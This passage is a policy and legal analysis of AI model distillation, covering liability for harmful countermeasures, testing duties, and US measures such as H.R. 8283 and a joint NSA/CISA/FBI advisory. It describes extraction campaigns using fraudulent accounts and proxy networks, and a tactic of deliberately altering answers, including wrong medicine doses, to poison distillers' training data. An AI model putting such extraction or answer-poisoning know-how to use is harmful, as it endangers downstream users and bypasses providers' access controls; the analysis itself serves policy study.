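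A provider's liability depends greatly on how it defends against distillation. A provider that refuses requests, slows its service or shortens explanations gives the distiller less to learn from. A provider that inserts wrong doses into its answers endangers people who will use the student model, and expects the errors to spread. It could not claim merely to have answered a customer's question, and the distiller's misconduct would be a poor excuse for harming a child. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser injured by a spring-loaded shotgun that a property owner had set in an empty farmhouse. The owner could protect the house, but not with a trap likely to cause serious injury.

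A deliberate error would also be easier to trace. If the provider chose an unusual figure to recognise later, finding it in the student model would be strong evidence that the provider's act had contributed to the injury. Because detection systems make mistakes, some altered answers would reach honest customers. If the provider wrongly flagged a hospital's account and sent it a false dosage figure, an injured patient would not need to prove anything about distillation.

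The downstream developer would still be liable in the EU for selling a defective assistant. In a negligence case, it could argue that the provider deceived it, but it should have checked medical answers from any source, especially those it obtained through false accounts.

### What counts as reasonable testing

There is no settled standard of care for distilled models. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a state judge in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over false statements that ChatGPT had made about him. She found no evidence of negligence and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. Those points would carry less weight for a product that a pharmacy offers specifically to advise parents.

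American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose that for $6,000 a pharmacist could check 2,000 of the assistant's answers about doses, and this would cut the chance of a serious poisoning from 1% to 0.1%. If such an injury costs $2 million, the check prevents an expected loss of $18,000, so skipping it would look careless.

The downstream developer should test the assistant as parents will use it, with the final system prompt and questions that leave out the product's strength. It should also run the same questions on model W, vary the wording and the system prompt, and avoid relying on a grader from the teacher's family. A pharmacist should review the answers, and the developer should repeat the tests after each update.

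The pharmacy chain cannot inspect the weights, but it can ask for the results and test the products it sells most often. The upstream developer can test its own model and tell permitted users about serious flaws, though it cannot test student models it doesn't know about.

### Deletion and retraining

Once the developer learns of the injury, it can delete batch 7, but the fault remains in the assistant's weights. Retraining from model W without the batch may remove the fault, provided W did not already have it. Either way, the developer would have to repeat the tests and replace every copy it had licensed and every other model trained on the batch. If it had published the weights, it could not recall copies that other people had downloaded.

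Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that later filtering or unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) cannot undo liability for unlawful training. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen property. Their argument concerns wrongs such as copyright infringement, which they regard as complete once the developer copies the material. An injury claim, by contrast, requires harm to a person, so there is nothing to compensate if the developer fixes the assistant before anyone follows its advice. A later fix protects other children but does not cancel the claim of a child already injured.

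Under the EU directive, an update alone does not prove that the old version was defective, and American federal courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence or a defect. Delaying a repair is riskier than making one, because in the EU a developer that can still update the assistant may be liable for failing to provide an update needed to keep it safe.

The directive provides for compensation but not for the destruction of a model. US regulators have sometimes required deletion. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app company Everalbum of deceiving its users and required it to delete face recognition models built with their photos. An injury alone would be a weaker basis for such an order if retraining could make the model safe. Immediate deletion could also destroy the best evidence of what the student had inherited. The developer should withdraw the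 faulty version but keep a secure copy and its records until the claims are over. In the EU, an injured person can usually start a case up to ten years after a product's release.

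## Government measures against unauthorised distillation

The measures that the US government adopted or proposed in 2026 aim to stop foreign companies from distilling American models, whereas liability rules compensate people whom a student model harms. Most of the measures are voluntary or not yet law.

### The White House memorandum

The April memo in which Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese companies of distillation is known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it commits the government to telling US AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, helping them coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

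The memo is addressed to federal agencies, so it requires nothing of AI companies. Its promise to "explore" measures does not commit the government to any penalty. Kratsios named no companies in the memo (Defense One, 2026). But the next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

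Government Executive (2026) reported that, in a June memorandum, the president told senior officials, including the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models.

### What H.R. 8283 would punish

The most far-reaching proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

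1. It gets round access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The bill applies only if the teacher model's owner is American and the attacker is foreign. The attacker need not be Chinese, because any foreign person or company that attempts such an attack counts as an "entity of concern", wherever it is based. xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models would fall outside the bill because xAI is American.

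The third condition can turn a breach of contract into grounds for sanctions. Suppose a French company buys answers from Grok through an account in its own name and uses them to train a private spam filter. Grok's business terms forbid training any AI system on output without permission, so the company could meet the definition. OpenAI's May 2025 terms allowed private classifiers, so the company could have trained the same filter on OpenAI's answers. Whether the company risks US sanctions would therefore depend on contracts that the model developers write and can change.

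The definition probably covers using a competitor's model as a grader, since scores can improve another model. But it may not cover SenseTime's purchase of Claude conversations from vendors, because SenseTime did not query Claude to get them. It excludes open-weight teacher models such as GPT-oss-20b, which US agencies included in their accusations against Moonshot.

Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and timing, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. They would not have to prove that the outputs entered training or changed the released model, the two claims with the weakest public evidence.

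### From a public list to sanctions

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to determine which companies had carried out attacks or run fraudulent account networks. It would report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law and publish the attackers' names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. The original draft assigned the assessment and the list to the State Department, but the *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) moved them to Commerce.

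A company on this list would not automatically face a penalty, but a committee of agencies would have to vote on adding some companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. As drafted, the bill requires this vote only for attacks that happen after the first assessment. The committee must vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, there would be only 30 days of attacks to consider. The required vote would not cover the campaigns of 2026, although Commerce can already add companies to the Entity List.

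The president could go further and block a company's property, which would freeze its assets in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with it. The bill allows this for past attacks but does not require it. Just Security's article describes that discretion as useful, because the president could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped its campaign.

Sanctions would also bind Americans. Banks and cloud providers would have to check their customers against the sanctions lists, and anyone who dealt with a blocked company could face civil or criminal penalties. Just Security's article warns of hard questions for US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies and to cost the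 government $35 million through 2031, including the cost of five full-time staff.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 on 22 April to send the amended bill to the full House, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). By early December, there was no sign that either the House or the Senate had voted on it. Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Congress could attach the bill to the annual defence bill, as Just Security's article suggested. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

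### Voluntary guidance

A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 October that Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides were sponsoring it in the House. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open-weight models develop. The bill would also create a group of government and industry representatives to write standards for using AI in cyber defence. It does not appear to have advanced since October.

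US companies already have some official advice. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three steps:

1. **Detect suspicious use.** Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business.
2. **Subtly alter responses to suspected distillers.** This is meant to make the answers less valuable as training data.
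3. **Share intelligence across organisations.** Model providers, cloud platforms and resellers would compare what they see.

The second recommendation could endanger people who use the student model, because the agencies' summary does not rule out wrong answers, such as an incorrect medicine dose. It may also work poorly, because the agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to detect such countermeasures.

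The third recommendation addresses a weakness in each provider's monitoring. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across several services and switch automatically when one route is blocked. A single provider may therefore see only a small part of a campaign.

### Can competitors share what they know?

The Frontier Model Forum already helps some large developers share information, but its members worry about antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". The Forum's members do not include Grok's developer, which the article calls SpaceXAI, or any start-ups or smaller companies.

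The legal risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. Sharing network addresses or signs of fraudulent accounts is probably lawful, but lawyers may need to examine each case. An agreement to delay new models or limit who can use them is riskier, because it resembles an agreement to restrict supply. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made companies less certain of what the law allows.

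Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. The bill would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks or help one another address them. These risks include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that poses a significant threat to national security. The bill would also protect companies that coordinate delays, if they notify the Justice Department first.

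A company that relied on this protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office adds that price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. The bill was apparently still waiting for a vote in early December. Just Security's second article supports the bill, and its writers' organisation advised the sponsors.

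Sharing information could also magnify mistakes. If one provider wrongly flagged a customer and the others relied on its warning, the customer could lose access to several leading models at once. The bill's good-faith requirement might not help that customer, because the companies could all have made an honest mistake.

### The case for stronger action

One argument for stronger action is that distillation removes safeguards. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Just Security's second article points out that a provider can monitor a closed model and block misuse, but cannot do either once people have downloaded a model's weights. However, this applies to any open-weight model, distilled or not. Evidence is mixed on whether distillation itself weakens refusals.

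Distillation may also undermine US limits on selling advanced chips to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese companies avoid the effect of those limits by distilling American models instead of training their own. But distillers also need chips to train and run the student model. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore recommends that the Commerce Department consider the risk of distillation when it decides on chip exports and when Chinese companies rent American chips abroad.

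The third concern is investment. Harrigan told Johnson that Chinese companies could stay six to 12 months behind American ones for 5% to 10% of the spending, then overtake them if the US market faltered. Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. But his organisation represents the companies that want protection, and these figures do not separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own research.

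### Objections to the bill

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but objects to sanctions that depend on private terms of service. These terms differ between companies, change often and may forbid conduct that poses little security risk. She would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would exclude the French company with the spam filter but still cover a company that opened thousands of false accounts.

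Maldonado also expects the public list to rely on what AI companies tell the government, without independent checks. The bill requires officials to consult other companies and academic experts, but forbids them to publish an upstream developer's confidential information on the list without the developer's permission. A listed company might never see the logs behind the accusation, and the bill contains no procedure for challenging a listing. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing.

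Just Security's first article makes a reasonable case that the bill could improve the evidence. Most public evidence so far comes from the companies making the accusations, and the bill would require officials to report to Congress on the attackers' methods and the consequences of successful attacks. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. But the bill does not require officials to test how much distillation improved any particular model.

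The bill protects only closed-source models, but Maldonado worries that political pressure could extend such rules, and wants explicit exemptions for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The current text could already affect foreign researchers, because it has no exception for small or non-commercial projects. A university team in Zurich that repeated the Alpaca experiment in breach of a provider's terms could meet the bill's definition, although a Stanford team would not face these sanctions for the same work.

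### Fraudulent access or distillation itself?

Sokhansanj wants the government to focus on fraudulent access. It could help companies find false accounts and proxy networks, clarify what antitrust law lets them share, and support cases under computer access laws against people who evade a ban. He accepts that sanctions may have a role, but thinks they may work better as punishment or as a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation.

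IAPS recommends treating distillation itself as trade secret theft for companies identified under H.R. 8283, so that the government can use sanctions from a 2022 law on trade secrets. Officials could then treat a company as a thief of trade secrets even though courts have not decided whether a model's answers contain any. Sokhansanj opposes the change and warns that such a definition could spread to private lawsuits.

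Before the government adopts stronger measures, Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to investigate how much distillation contributes to the threat. CAISI could study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it passes on or removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. It could also study which kinds of access to a teacher model matter most.

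A useful test would be to train one copy of a model on a closed American model's outputs, a second copy without them, and a third on an open-weight model's outputs. Comparing the three could show how much the closed model adds. It could not show how much Claude contributed to Qwen, because CAISI does not have Alibaba's other training data. The test would also take time, and supporters of the bill could fairly answer that using fraudulent accounts is wrong whether or not it produces a better student model.

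### China's response

China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures if the United States imposes sanctions. These might mainly affect American companies that do more business in China than OpenAI and Anthropic do, such as chipmakers. H.R. 8283 would also give some support to the ministry's complaint of double standards, because it would punish foreign companies for distilling American models but not American companies that break a Chinese developer's terms.

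### What users would gain

These measures mainly protect upstream developers. The table shows whom each would bind and what it would offer someone who uses a student model.

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status in early December 2026 | What it offers users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Federal agencies | In effect since April | No right to information or compensation |
| H.R. 8283 | Federal agencies, sanctioned foreign companies and Americans who deal with them | A House committee has approved it | Names of companies found to have carried out attacks |
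| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Companies that want its antitrust protection | Introduced in July | Possible indirect benefits if companies share safety risks |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST | Proposed in October | Possible indirect benefits from voluntary cybersecurity standards |
| Joint advisory | Nobody | Published in September | No right to information or compensation; altered answers could add a risk |

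None of these measures requires downstream developers to tell users which other models their models learned from, though the EU's rules partly do. The public list under H.R. 8283 would name companies but would not have to identify their student models or the teachers. A separate bill that Congress was considering in September would publicise the risks of Chinese open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A warning based on a developer's nationality would not show users what a particular model had inherited, or cover an American model with the same teacher.

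IAPS proposes barring federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with exceptions for national security and research. This comes closer to protecting users, but it would protect only the government, and it would exclude models because of who made them, whether or not they had inherited a flaw.

H.R. 8283 also gives injured people no new claim. In the fever-medicine example, sanctions on a foreign downstream developer could make it harder for the family to collect damages, because they might need a US government licence to collect from frozen assets. The pharmacy chain might also need a licence to pay the developer for a repair. If the developer had trained on the teacher's answers with permission, the bill would not apply, even if the upstream developer had known about the dosing fault and kept quiet.
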